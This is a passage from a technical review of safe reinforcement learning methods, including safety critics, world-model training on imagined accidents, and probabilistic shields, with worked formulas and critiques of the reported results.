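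Each method's score was its number of successes plus 1, divided by its number of violations plus 1. Across six simulated tasks, with ten runs each, Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. Three tasks involved steering a point around obstacles, two involved lifting a block without toppling others, and one was a maze that the agent saw only as images. Four of the five competing safety methods used the same pre-trained critic as Recovery RL, so its advantage over those four came mainly from how it used the critic's estimates.

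The ratio can make differences look large when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 50.5 if it has one violation and 10.1 if it has nine. In the block-lifting task without a moving obstacle, the planning version of Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than its competitors. The version without planning did much worse.

Thananjeyan and colleagues also tested the method on a real surgical robot. The robot had to use camera images to move the tip of its arm to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but they compared it with only two other methods and ran each method only three times.

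The recovery policy was already active for 83% to 86% of violations in the simulated maze, and for 95% to 98% in the simpler block-lifting task. In those cases, the critic's estimate was high enough to trigger a recovery, but the recovery policy could not prevent the failure, perhaps sometimes because the switch came too late. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy wasn't active for any of the violations, so the critic had missed them all.

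The settings on the surgical robot left little time to react. The critic's discount factor was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision certain to happen in five steps should score 0.55⁵, or 0.0503, just high enough to trigger a recovery. At six steps, the score is 0.028, so the task policy keeps control. A higher discount factor would give more warning, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too high, risk estimates rise across so much of the space that they no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones.

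More recent critics still make both kinds of error. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that, across three simulated tasks, a critic had classified the action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of violations. In the rest, the critic had classified the action as unsafe, but the agent failed anyway.

Recovery policies can also cause problems. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated four-legged "ant" with a weak recovery controller, and 8.7% of the controller's interventions ended in a fall. Their PPO adaptation of Recovery RL did not reach the required reward in any of ten runs, while their own method, which treats the recovery controller's steps differently during learning, reached it in all ten.

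### Predicting a fall half a second ahead

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) try to give a walking robot more warning before a fall. Their critic predicts whether the robot will stay up for the next H steps. It learns from direct labels instead of bootstrapping, and each recorded state is labeled safe if the robot did not fall within H steps of it. A later fall counts for less, because the state may have had less to do with it.

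As with the fear model, separate buffers for safe and unsafe states keep old failures in the training data. With the listed settings, 80% of each batch comes from the unsafe buffer. Additional loss terms smooth the critic's score, so it declines gradually before a fall instead of dropping at the last moment. Ju and colleagues train five such critics and combine their predictions, giving the most weight to the pessimistic ones.

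The filter limits how quickly the safety score can fall. With the paper's settings, the score can fall in one step at most halfway to a safety margin of 0.5. If the score is 0.9, the next one must be at least 0.7. If it is already below the margin, at 0.3, the next one must rise to at least 0.4.

If the robot's proposed action would break this rule, the filter changes it by the smallest amount that should fix the problem. Suppose the action is a single number, the next score has to be 0.7, and the critic predicts 0.6. If the score rises by 0.5 for every unit added to the action, the filter adds 0.2. A real robot's action has many numbers, one or more for each joint, but a single formula still gives the answer:

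new action = proposed action + a × shortfall/(‖a‖² + σ²/λ)

Here a is the gradient, which measures how much the score changes when each part of the action changes slightly, and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. σ is the disagreement between the five critics, and the constant λ controls how much that disagreement reduces the correction. The formula assumes that the score changes linearly with the action, so large corrections are less reliable.

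Unlike redrawing, this filter can produce an action that the policy would hardly ever propose. It is also differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how changing the policy would change the filtered action. Ju and colleagues use this to train the policy to propose actions that need less correction.

The researchers compared their critic with the one from SafeFall, an earlier system that predicts falls so that a humanoid robot can switch to a protective way of falling. Both critics learned on flat ground in simulation, and the tests included stronger pushes than the training did.

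| | Ju and colleagues | SafeFall |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before a fall, flat ground | 30.0 steps | 12.1 steps |
| Warning before a fall, uneven ground | 24.8 steps | 16.8 steps |
| Missed falls, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Missed falls, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |

The robot makes 50 decisions per second, so 30 steps is 0.6 seconds and 12 steps is 0.24. Some of the extra warning probably comes from a general tendency to raise alarms early. The best-performing horizon was 25 steps, so an average warning of 30 steps means that many alarms came before the period in which the critic should predict a fall. SafeFall also needs less warning for its purpose, and its labels mark only the last tenth of a second before a fall as unsafe. The error rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's overall accuracy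 figures, which are only 55% to 62% for both critics, so the error rates are more useful for comparing the critics than as exact values.

Policies trained with the new filter completed more episodes than ordinary PPO policies when Ju and colleagues disturbed the robot's actions or pushed it. They also did better than policies with a filter that looks only one step ahead. When the same filter used SafeFall's critic, it did about as well under disturbed actions but worse under pushes, especially on uneven ground. A horizon of one step gave too little warning, while 50 steps made the robot too cautious and sometimes lowered its success rate.

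These results come from finished policies with the filter still on, so they do not show how well the policies would walk without it. Ju and colleagues do not report the number of falls during training, so it is unclear whether the robots fell less often while learning. All the tests were in simulation.

### Who pays for the failures in the training data?

A critic has to learn from failures, and in the main experiments by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, the agent experiences those failures itself. Recovery RL collects many of these failures before the agent starts its task, and its success-to-violation ratio excludes them. For the surgical robot, the critic received 6,000 transitions before the task began, of which 649 contained violations. For the maze with images, 3,466 of 20,000 transitions contained violations.

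Failures can still be less harmful if they happen at an earlier stage. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest collecting them in simulation, while the robot moves slowly or while a person is present, or using existing records such as those of car accidents. The data don't have to show the agent's eventual task, so several tasks could share them. In the simpler block-lifting task, Recovery RL still did well with only 1,000 earlier transitions instead of 20,000, which would include about 18 violations if the proportion was the same. It did much worse without any pre-training.

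But earlier data protect the agent only from the dangers they cover. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a method that trains a safety policy before the agent explores. Most of the remaining mistakes happened because the safety policy had not trained enough in some parts of the environment.

Failure counts can also leave out the training behind a ready-made recovery controller. Using one, Daneshmand and colleagues recorded 255 times fewer training falls than with ordinary PPO on a simulated two-legged runner, 43 times fewer on the ant and 21 times fewer on a model of a commercial four-legged robot. These figures exclude the controller's own training, which was done separately in simulation.

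Designers can also start from safe behavior instead of recorded failures. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) assumes that the agent has a safe baseline policy. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, start with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and gradually expand the region in which they can certify that the agent is safe. Their agents had no violations during training on simple tasks whose states consist of two to four numbers, while earlier methods had hundreds before they earned decent rewards. The certificates are valid only if the learned model of the environment correctly estimates its own errors. Someone also has to provide the first safe policy, which is harder for a car on a motorway than for a robot arm that may only need to stay still.

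## Learning from imagined accidents in a model of the world

A safety critic learns from real failures, but an agent with a world model can replace some of these with simulated ones. It predicts where its actions would lead, and if a predicted state is unsafe, it learns from that state as if it had been there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses this idea in a method called Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO).

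The designers have to supply a rule for recognising unsafe states, such as a robot's head touching the ground. They don't need to know which actions lead to those states, because the agent learns from ordinary experience how its body moves. The program can then apply the rule to predicted states that the agent has never visited.

### Learning the model and simulating ten steps

SMBPO's world model is an ensemble, a group of neural networks that learn the same task. Each network takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward, giving a margin of error for its predictions. The networks learn from the same data, but they start from different random weights and receive the data in a different order. They therefore tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce.

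The agent first collects some data with a random policy. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent runs an episode with its current policy and adds the transitions to the replay buffer.
2. The networks train on all the real data so far.
3. The program picks states from the replay buffer and simulates 10 steps from each. At every step, the current policy chooses an action and a randomly chosen network predicts the result.
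4. The Q-function and the policy train on batches that are 10% real and 90% simulated.

The simulated runs are short because errors build up as each prediction becomes the input for the next. If the error grew by 20% at each step, it would be about 6 times as large after 10 steps and 237 times as large after 30. Starting each run from a real state keeps the predictions close to what the agent has experienced.

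When a simulated step ends in an unsafe state, a fixed penalty replaces the value of future rewards in the learning target. Updates to the Q-function then carry this penalty back to earlier moves, as they would after a real accident.

### The point where failure becomes unavoidable

Thomas and colleagues call a state irrecoverable if failure has not happened yet but no action can prevent it, as when a car is too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. They assume that the agent always fails within some number of steps, H*, of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H* is roughly the time it takes to stop.

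A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. At ten decisions per second, stopping takes 25 steps. Suppose a pedestrian is 24 metres away. After 10 simulated steps the car has travelled 16 metres if it braked and 20 if it didn't, so neither run contains a collision. The simulation has to continue for 20 steps to show that the car hits the pedestrian even if it brakes the whole way.

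A shorter run can still be useful because the Q-function estimates the value of its last state, and other simulated runs may already have lowered that estimate. But those runs must start from real states in the replay buffer, and an agent that has never driven dangerously close to a pedestrian has few suitable starting states.

Designers usually don't know H*. Thomas and colleagues tried runs of 5 and 10 steps, found that 10 worked slightly better, and used 10 for all their tasks.

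### How large must the penalty be?

If the penalty is too small, an agent may prefer a route that earns a lot of reward and then ends in a crash. To find the smallest penalty that prevents this, Thomas and colleagues treat an unsafe state as one that the agent can never leave, where it gets a reward of −C at every step. With a discount factor γ, this is the same as a single penalty of C/(1 − γ) on arrival. All other rewards lie between r_min and r_max.

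An unsafe move leads to failure within H* steps. At best, the agent earns r_max on each of those steps and −C forever after, so the move is worth at most:

[r_max (1 − γ^H\*) − C γ^H\*] / (1 − γ)

After a safe move, the agent can avoid failure forever. Even if it earns only r_min at every step, the move is worth at least r_min/(1 − γ). The penalty is large enough if the best unsafe move is worth less than the worst safe one. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and rearranging gives:

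C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H\* − r_max

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and H* is 10. Then γ^H\* is 0.904 and C must be above 0.106, equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6. Ten steps of maximum reward total 9.56 after discounting, and a penalty of 10.6 that arrives ten steps later also discounts to 9.56, so the two cancel. With any larger penalty, the route to the crash has a negative return, while a safe route's return is at least zero.

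The necessary penalty grows quickly with the delay, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty while the agent collects more reward on the way. The penalty must be about 173 if failure can take 100 steps and about 15,100 if it can take 500. If the designers set the penalty for a 10-step delay but failure can take 20 steps, the agent can earn 18.2 before the crash and lose only 8.6 to the discounted penalty. The net return of 9.6 is better than that of a safe route that earns nothing.

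This derivation assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. In an environment with randomness, almost every action has some risk. Thomas and colleagues outline an extension that rejects an action if its risk of failure is at least p, even with the best possible choices afterwards. It assumes that such an action leads to failure within H steps with a probability of at least q. Unless all rewards are negative, their penalty formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But their definitions make q at most p, so no penalty is large enough. Two actions with risks just above and just below p have almost the same expected penalty, so a small difference in reward can outweigh the difference in penalty.

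### When the model misses a danger

An agent that trains in a world model can also learn to exploit the model's errors. Training favors whichever actions earn the most simulated reward, and these may include dangerous actions that the model wrongly predicts to be safe.

Thomas and colleagues prove that a more cautious version of their method would avoid this. In that version, the model predicts a set of possible next states that always includes the true one, and the agent values each action by the worst state in the set. This cautious value is never higher than the action's true value. If the penalty is large enough, an unsafe action's true value is always below r_min/(1 − γ). So if any action has a cautious value at or above that level, the action with the highest cautious value must be safe. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so wide that no action reaches that level, and then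 the theorem doesn't guarantee safety.

In the experiments, the agents averaged the networks' predictions instead of using the worst one. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because using the worst prediction made the agents too cautious to explore. But an average can hide one network's prediction of an accident. Suppose four of five networks predict that a long stride will keep a robot upright, with a value of 50, and the fifth predicts a fall, with a value of −10.6. The average is 37.9, so the agent would choose the stride over a careful step worth 30, even though it would reject the stride if it used the worst prediction.

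### Results on four simulated robots

The experiments used four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They earned reward for moving forward, minus a small penalty for effort. A violation, which ended the episode, meant falling over or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. These tasks often include a bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed this bonus so that the reward would not already encourage safety.

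"Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future" compared SMBPO with six other agents. Two used the same kind of world model without the penalty, and one of those got the bonus for staying up. The other four had no world model. Two of these, Recovery RL and SQRL, use a safety critic to reject risky actions.

Across five random seeds, SMBPO earned returns similar to or higher than those of the four agents without a world model, with far fewer violations. The paper plots these results as curves and does not give totals. The agent that used the same world model without the penalty or bonus had competitive sample efficiency but more violations. Much of the fast learning therefore seems to come from the world model, and the extra safety seems to come from the penalty. Larger penalties reduced violations further but slowed learning.

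SMBPO had some advantages in this comparison. It could use the designers' rule to recognise simulated failures, whereas the safety critics had to learn from real ones. The critics also gave very little warning. On the hopper, the discount factor was 0.6 and the risk threshold was 0.3. A fall that is certain to happen in three steps scores 0.6³, or about 0.22, so Recovery RL and SQRL would step in only when a fall was at most two steps away, while SMBPO simulated ten steps ahead. But SMBPO needed a lot of computing time, up to 72 hours on one graphics processor for each run.

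### Asking a person to judge imagined behavior

Some unsafe states are easy to recognise but hard to define in a rule. *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019) gives the example of an embarrassing email to one's boss. It describes ReQueST, a DeepMind method in which a person judges simulated behaviour before the agent acts in the real environment.

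ReQueST starts with a world model trained on random behavior or safe demonstrations. It uses this model to generate short sequences of behavior, and a person gives each step a reward. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rewards. When the person is satisfied with its predictions, the agent starts acting. The agent simulates possible plans and follows the one with the highest predicted reward.

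Random sequences would rarely show the person anything dangerous, so the program searches for useful ones. It looks for:

- behavior on which several reward models disagree
- behavior with a very high predicted reward, which may reveal something bad that the reward model wrongly rates as good
- behavior with a very low predicted reward, which often includes accidents
- behavior unlike anything the person has seen so far.

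In a car racing game, the search for low rewards produced a car that drove straight onto the grass.

Leike and Reddy tested ReQueST with simulated users. In a simple navigation task, the agent started in one corner of a square during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. Earlier methods collected data by having the agent act in the training environment, where it quickly found the goal and never learned about the trap. Agents trained this way crashed in about 70% to 90% of tests. With ReQueST, the crash rate fell from about 90% to zero as the simulated user answered more queries, and the agent reached the goal in roughly 60% to 80% of tests. In the racing game, ReQueST's reward peaked at nearly 1,700, while the other methods stayed below 1,000.

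*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the idea with feedback from real people and a more realistic 3D world. The agent had to collect up to three apples using only a first-person camera view. In one version it could fall off the edge of the arena, and in another it had to avoid bumping into blocks that controlled its reward signal.

The world model needed far more human work than the reward model. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, producing about 10 million video frames. Labelling clips for the reward model took only 10 hours. A contractor watched short simulated clips and drew a reward curve for each one. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped below zero near an edge or a block. The first 500 clips showed random behavior, and the other 200 showed behavior with an especially high or low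 predicted reward.

The agent simulated 128 random plans of 100 steps, picked the best, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again. Comparing so many plans makes even rare errors important. If all 128 plans were dangerous and the models wrongly rated 1% of dangerous plans as safe, there would be a 72% chance that at least one looked safe. The agent would then probably choose it. Showing people the plans with the highest predicted rewards can reveal such errors in the reward model before the agent acts on them, but it does not correct errors in the world model.

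In the cliff version, training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Most of the ReQueST falls were by the contractors as they explored the arena. The finished agent made very few mistakes and collected two of the three apples on average.

Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version without any of the exploration runs that contained an unsafe state. The resulting agent was about as safe, although its world model had never been trained on an example of a fall. This was possible partly because the contractors gave negative rewards for being near the edge, so the agent could learn to stay away without accurately predicting what happens beyond it. But a person can only give this kind of feedback if the danger is visible in the simulated video.

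### Looking ahead before every move in Atari games

World models can also protect an agent at the moment it acts. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, built a shield that simulates the near future before every move. It uses a world model that the agent learns while it plays, along with labels showing which states break an expert's safety rules. Many other shields need a simplified, finite model of the environment prepared in advance.

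Before each move, the program simulates 512 possible futures of 15 steps, in which the agent's usual policy chooses the actions. If at least 99% of them look safe, the usual policy makes the next move. Otherwise, when six or more look unsafe, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

Fifteen steps is about one second of play. Goodall and Belardinelli extend the shield's look-ahead to 30 steps without longer simulations by using safety critics to estimate the cost of what happens after the last simulated step. However, a simulated future counts as unsafe only if its predicted cost is at least 97% of the cost of a violation, so the shield reacts to failures beyond the first second only when the critics predict them with near certainty. If a critic estimates a 50% chance of failure after step 15, for example, the predicted cost is only about half that of a violation, and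 the future still counts as safe.

The program trains two critics to estimate risk and uses the lower estimate to avoid being overcautious. Bharadhwaj and colleagues instead train their conservative critic to overestimate risk.

Goodall and Belardinelli compared agents with and without the shield on two games. In Assault, the player must avoid lasers and keep the gun from overheating. In Seaquest, the rules also forbid surfacing with plenty of oxygen left unless the submarine is carrying six divers.

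| Game | Violations in training without shield | With shield | Best score without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 11,726 | 8,579 | 34,753 | 57,504 |
| Seaquest | 15,697 | 4,889 | 11,400 | 7,040 |

The shield reduced violations by 27% in Assault and by 69% in Seaquest. The best score rose in Assault and fell in Seaquest. These results come from one training run per agent and game, so the differences in score could be due to chance.

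Thousands of violations still happened, partly because the shield depends on a world model and a backup policy that are both poor at the start. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that enough simulated futures give an accurate estimate of the risk, but only if the world model is perfect, since any laser the model leaves out will be missing from all 512 futures.

### Training robot policies inside a video model

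*SafeDojo* (2026) applies learning from imagined accidents to vision-language-action models. These are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, such as to move a bowl, and output arm movements. The world model is a video generator adapted to predict what the camera would show after each movement.

The policy proposes eight small movements at a time, and the world model generates eight video frames. One network scores each frame for progress on the task, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The program repeats this process to simulate 16 attempts from the same starting image, then makes the better ones more likely in future. It measures an attempt's risk by its 16 most dangerous steps, so that averaging doesn't hide a brief collision. The program increases the penalty for risk if the average risk is above a limit of 0.2,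 and decreases it otherwise.

Collisions are rare in ordinary robot data. To give the models enough examples, the researchers used 1,500 recorded attempts from a physics simulator for each group of four tasks, half of them with collisions. The policy then improved without further collisions outside the video model.

The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to work around obstacles. In Level I, the obstacles are near the target object. In Level II, which the policies had not trained on, they are further from the target but in the arm's path. All the policies in the table started from the same policy, which had learned by copying collision-free demonstrations. SafeVLA adds training with a safety limit but no world model, while WMPO trains in a world model without a safety penalty.

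| Policy | Level I: success | Level I: success without collision | Level II: success | Level II: success without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 39.0% | 52.1% | 43.4% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 56.5% | 49.5% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 55.8% | 46.1% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 57.0% | 49.6% |

SafeDojo did best on Level I because it completed more tasks, but it did only about as well as SafeVLA on Level II. About 17% of its successful attempts involved a collision, the same share as for SafeVLA. The share was 26% for WMPO, which suggests that the safety penalty helps policies trained in a world model avoid collisions.

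On a real robot arm, SafeDojo completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision. Both averages were the best of the methods tested, although there were few trials. To adapt to the real robot, SafeDojo used 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no real accidents.

The collision network assesses a set of eight movements using the movements themselves and the situation just before them, not the predicted video. In a test on one task, adding the predicted frames raised collision-free success only from 48% to 50% and lowered overall success from 60% to 58%. With only the predictions, collision-free success was 36%. The researchers suggest that errors in the predicted frames made the assessments less reliable. Leaving the frames out doesn't fully solve this problem, because later movements in an attempt still depend on earlier predictions. The researchers also warn that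 the labels record only whether a collision happened, not how hard it was.

### Long tasks with a ten-step model

Simulations of 10 or 15 steps may be too short for an agent that has to find its way through a maze. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) keeps the simulations short and divides the task into stages. Its method, ITES, has two policies. The upper one picks a subgoal about 10 steps away, and the lower one moves the robot towards it.

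A cost model estimates whether a state is safe, and the upper policy uses it to choose safe subgoals. At first, the policy sometimes picked a safe spot that the robot couldn't easily reach because it was behind an obstacle. Gorbov and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the total cost over the rest of the episode. The lower policy trains on short simulations of the route to the subgoal. For each simulation, the program checks the safety of only one randomly chosen step, because checking every step made training less stable.

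The cost model has to learn from unbalanced data. If only 1% of an agent's experience is unsafe, a model that labels every state safe is 99% accurate but detects no unsafe states. ITES therefore trains its cost model on a buffer with a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states. Even so, after 30,000 preparatory random steps, the model detected only 20% to 30% of the dangerous states in one maze. It needed about 500,000 steps to become reliable, so it gave the agent little protection early in training.

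The main tests were two mazes for a four-legged robot and a task in which an arm pushes an object. The cost is the number of steps per episode in which the robot is too close to a wall or the object is in a forbidden area. SafeDreamer is an earlier method with a larger world model and no subgoals.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES: success | ITES: cost | SafeDreamer: success | SafeDreamer: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
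| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 0% | 13.0 |
| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 0% | 216 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 0% | 6.7 |

SafeDreamer's robot mostly stayed where it was in the C-shaped maze, so its low cost there is little evidence of safe navigation. A two-level agent with a safety penalty but no simulations is a fairer comparison for ITES. In the same maze, that agent succeeded about as often as ITES, but ITES had 42% lower costs.

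Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES met its cost limit consistently across seeds. But in the C-shaped maze, they report an average cost of 15.2 with a spread of 17.3. If that spread is the standard deviation over the five seeds, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five values between 0 and 25 with that average cannot have a standard deviation that large. The costs in the table are those of the finished policies and don't include violations during training.

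In a simpler navigation task, an agent that used the ten-step simulations without subgoals was much less safe than one that used the full method. Gorbov and colleagues could not lengthen the simulations because the world model's predictions then diverged. Subgoals avoid this problem as long as each stage is short and every danger shows up within it. But a robot that picks up too much speed in one stage may be unable to stop in the next.

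### What is known about model error

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviewed research on the safety of world models up to September 2026, citing 163 works. They find good evidence, mostly from simulations, that errors build up over long predictions and that planning can lead an agent to actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. They also report that more accurate one-step predictions do not necessarily lead to better control. A model can be very accurate on average and still be wrong about the few moments that matter for safety.

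Ensembles and cautious planning help, but only if the uncertainty estimates are right. Networks that learn from the same data can all make the same mistake, and then their agreement is misleading. Wang and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates can become unreliable when conditions change. Even estimates that are right on average may be wrong for rare hazards, or for the plans that an agent picks because they look good. Too much caution can also stop the agent from collecting the data that would correct the model.

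There is much less evidence on whether better models prevent real accidents. Few studies in the review measure both how confident a model is in dangerous situations and how risky the agent's chosen plans turn out to be. Wang and colleagues also point out that better sample efficiency does not by itself show that an agent explores more safely, and that a small test without accidents does not show that the risk is zero.

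One recommended check is to compare a model's uncertainty just before a violation with its uncertainty in unfamiliar but harmless situations. A car's model might assign high uncertainty to an unusual billboard and no uncertainty to an incorrect braking distance. A planner that relied on those estimates would slow down for the billboard and brake too late for a pedestrian.

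## Shields computed from a learned Markov model

The shield for Atari games in the previous section simulated 512 possible futures before each move. If a task has only a few thousand states, a program can instead calculate the risk of every action directly. This requires a Markov decision process (MDP), a model that gives the probability of each possible next state after each action in each state. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) build this model from the agent's experience and use it to compute a shield, which they update as the model improves.

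These methods assume that the designers know which next states are possible after each action, but not how likely each one is. For a robot on an icy ledge, the designers would know that a step forward can either move it one step along or make it fall, but the robot would have to learn how often it falls. It also can't start practising from an arbitrary state. Every episode begins at the usual starting point, so accidents during data collection count as training violations.

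The state must include everything that affects what happens next. If a car's state included its position but not its speed, the model would average over fast and slow approaches to the same corner, and the estimated risk would be wrong for both.

### Estimating probabilities from counts

The program counts how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. When an action has been tried only a few times in a state, the observed fractions are unreliable. Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways to handle this.

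The simplest method is maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which adds imaginary observations to the real ones. The experiments used nine for each possible result. If an action has two possible results, each therefore starts with a probability of 50%, and real data gradually outweigh this guess.

The second estimator is called probably approximately correct (PAC). It produces an interval that should contain the true probability. The basic method comes from Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who compute shields from a fixed set of data. They extend the interval on each side of the estimate by

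√( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action and δ is the accepted chance that this interval misses the true value. Brorholt and colleagues accept a 10% chance that any interval in the whole model is wrong, and divide it among all the uncertain transitions.

The third estimator, linearly updating intervals (LUI), starts with a wide interval and narrows it as data arrive. In the experiments, the starting interval had the same weight as 10 observations, or 5 if the data contradicted it, so that the data would correct a bad starting guess sooner. LUI has no statistical guarantee, but it needs far less data than PAC.

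Suppose a step on the ledge could end in a fall but never does. With MAP, the estimated chance of a fall drops to 5% after 162 tries. With LUI, the upper end of the interval, starting from 100%, reaches 5% after 190 tries. With PAC, this takes roughly 2,000 tries in a model with 1,000 uncertain transitions.

### From single steps to total risk

Next, a program called PRISM calculates the chance that the agent will enter an unsafe state within a set number of steps, 100 by default. It works backwards, starting with no steps left, when the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, an action's risk is the average risk of the states it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The program keeps the lowest risk in each state, then uses those values to calculate the risk with two steps left, and so on. With 400 states and four actions, 100 steps require only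 160,000 of these averages.

For example, suppose action A fails immediately with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads to a state where the remaining risk is 0.2. Its total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so its survival chance is 0.72. Action B has a survival chance of 0.95. A shield that requires at least 80% of the best available survival chance blocks A, because 0.72/0.95 is about 76%.

Calculating risk from intervals also requires choosing a value from each one. If A's chance of failing immediately is between 0.05 and 0.2, its total risk is between 0.24 and 0.36. A robust shield uses 0.36, and an optimistic shield uses 0.24.

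Brorholt and colleagues use a fixed limit instead of the 80% rule. Their shield allows every action with a survival chance of at least 95%, so B just passes and A fails. If no action reaches 95%, the shield allows those within one percentage point of the best. If A's only alternative had a survival chance of 70%, the agent would have to take A. This fallback is necessary because, as *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, a fixed limit can leave the agent with no permitted action, whereas a limit relative to the safest action never blocks that action.

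An earlier relative rule, from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018), compares risks instead of survival chances. It allows an action if the action's risk, multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, is no higher than the lowest available risk. If that number is 0.8 and the safest action is B, with a risk of 0.05, other actions are allowed only if their risk is at most 0.0625. If any action has zero risk, the rule blocks every action with nonzero risk.

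### What protects the agent at the start?

Before the first episode, the program has no counts, so the first shield depends on the list of possible transitions and the starting guesses. It can identify actions that cannot lead to danger. In other states, a robust shield may rate every action as almost certain to fail. The fallback rule then allows them all, because each is within one percentage point of the best, so the shield blocks very little even though its risk estimates are at their most pessimistic. An optimistic shield also blocks little at first, because it rates almost every action as safe.

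By default, the program recalculates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes. Until the first update, the agent's main protection is learning from penalties for past violations. Brorholt and colleagues found that robust shields mostly used the fallback rule during this period. In three of the five tasks, the reward dropped at the first update and recovered as the policy adapted. The drop is consistent with the new shield being much stricter than the old one.

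The shield also never covers random exploration. At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of taking a random action, chosen from all actions, including blocked ones. A 100-step episode therefore has about five unprotected actions. Brorholt and colleagues allow blocked actions here on purpose, because a robust shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the agent has hardly tried. As with a safety critic, an overestimate of an action's risk can remain if the agent never tries that action.

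Agents that explored only permitted actions stopped trying anything new once the shield had found one acceptable route. In two of the tested tasks, this kept them from discovering better routes, while in some others it made no significant difference. The comparison covers only the finished policies, so it does not measure how many extra accidents the unprotected exploration caused.

### Five small tasks

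The tasks had between 202 and 2,000 states. In the first, an aircraft had to avoid another plane that changed altitude at random. In "antlion", an ant had to get around a predator and was more likely to slip towards it the closer it got. "Sinkholes" had several goals and holes. In "crossroads", the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier but more rewarding one, then followed it for 100 steps. In "gravity", the agent collected rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that could pull it in.

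Brorholt and colleagues ran each of 21 configurations 100 times. They compared an agent using the adaptive shield with an agent that had only penalties for violations and no shield, and with an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. In most tasks, the two shielded agents had about the same number of violations during training. The unshielded agent generally had more violations, especially in crossroads and gravity. The paper plots these counts as curves and does not list totals.

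This safety can reduce the reward that the finished policies earn. In gravity, the unshielded agent earned 30.4 but entered an unsafe state in 99% of episodes. The agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.9, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, and the agent with the adaptive shield earned 8.3, with 4% unsafe. In crossroads, the adaptive shield reduced unsafe episodes from 40% to zero and the reward from 9.6 to 5.1.

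Much depends on how far ahead the shield looks:

| Steps ahead | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 22.2 | 21.5% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 13.6 | 6.9% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.0% |

In crossroads, even with a 75-step lookahead, the shield let the agent take the riskier road, presumably because most of the danger came near the end. In gravity, looking further ahead steadily improved safety but left the agent with almost no reward.

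Jansen and colleagues had a similar problem in the game Pac-Man, where their shield looked 10 steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, it won almost none with or without the shield, because looking 10 steps ahead wasn't enough to avoid being surrounded. Looking further ahead also causes problems, because errors in a learned model build up with every step, and over unlimited time the chance of an accident is often 100% whatever the agent does.

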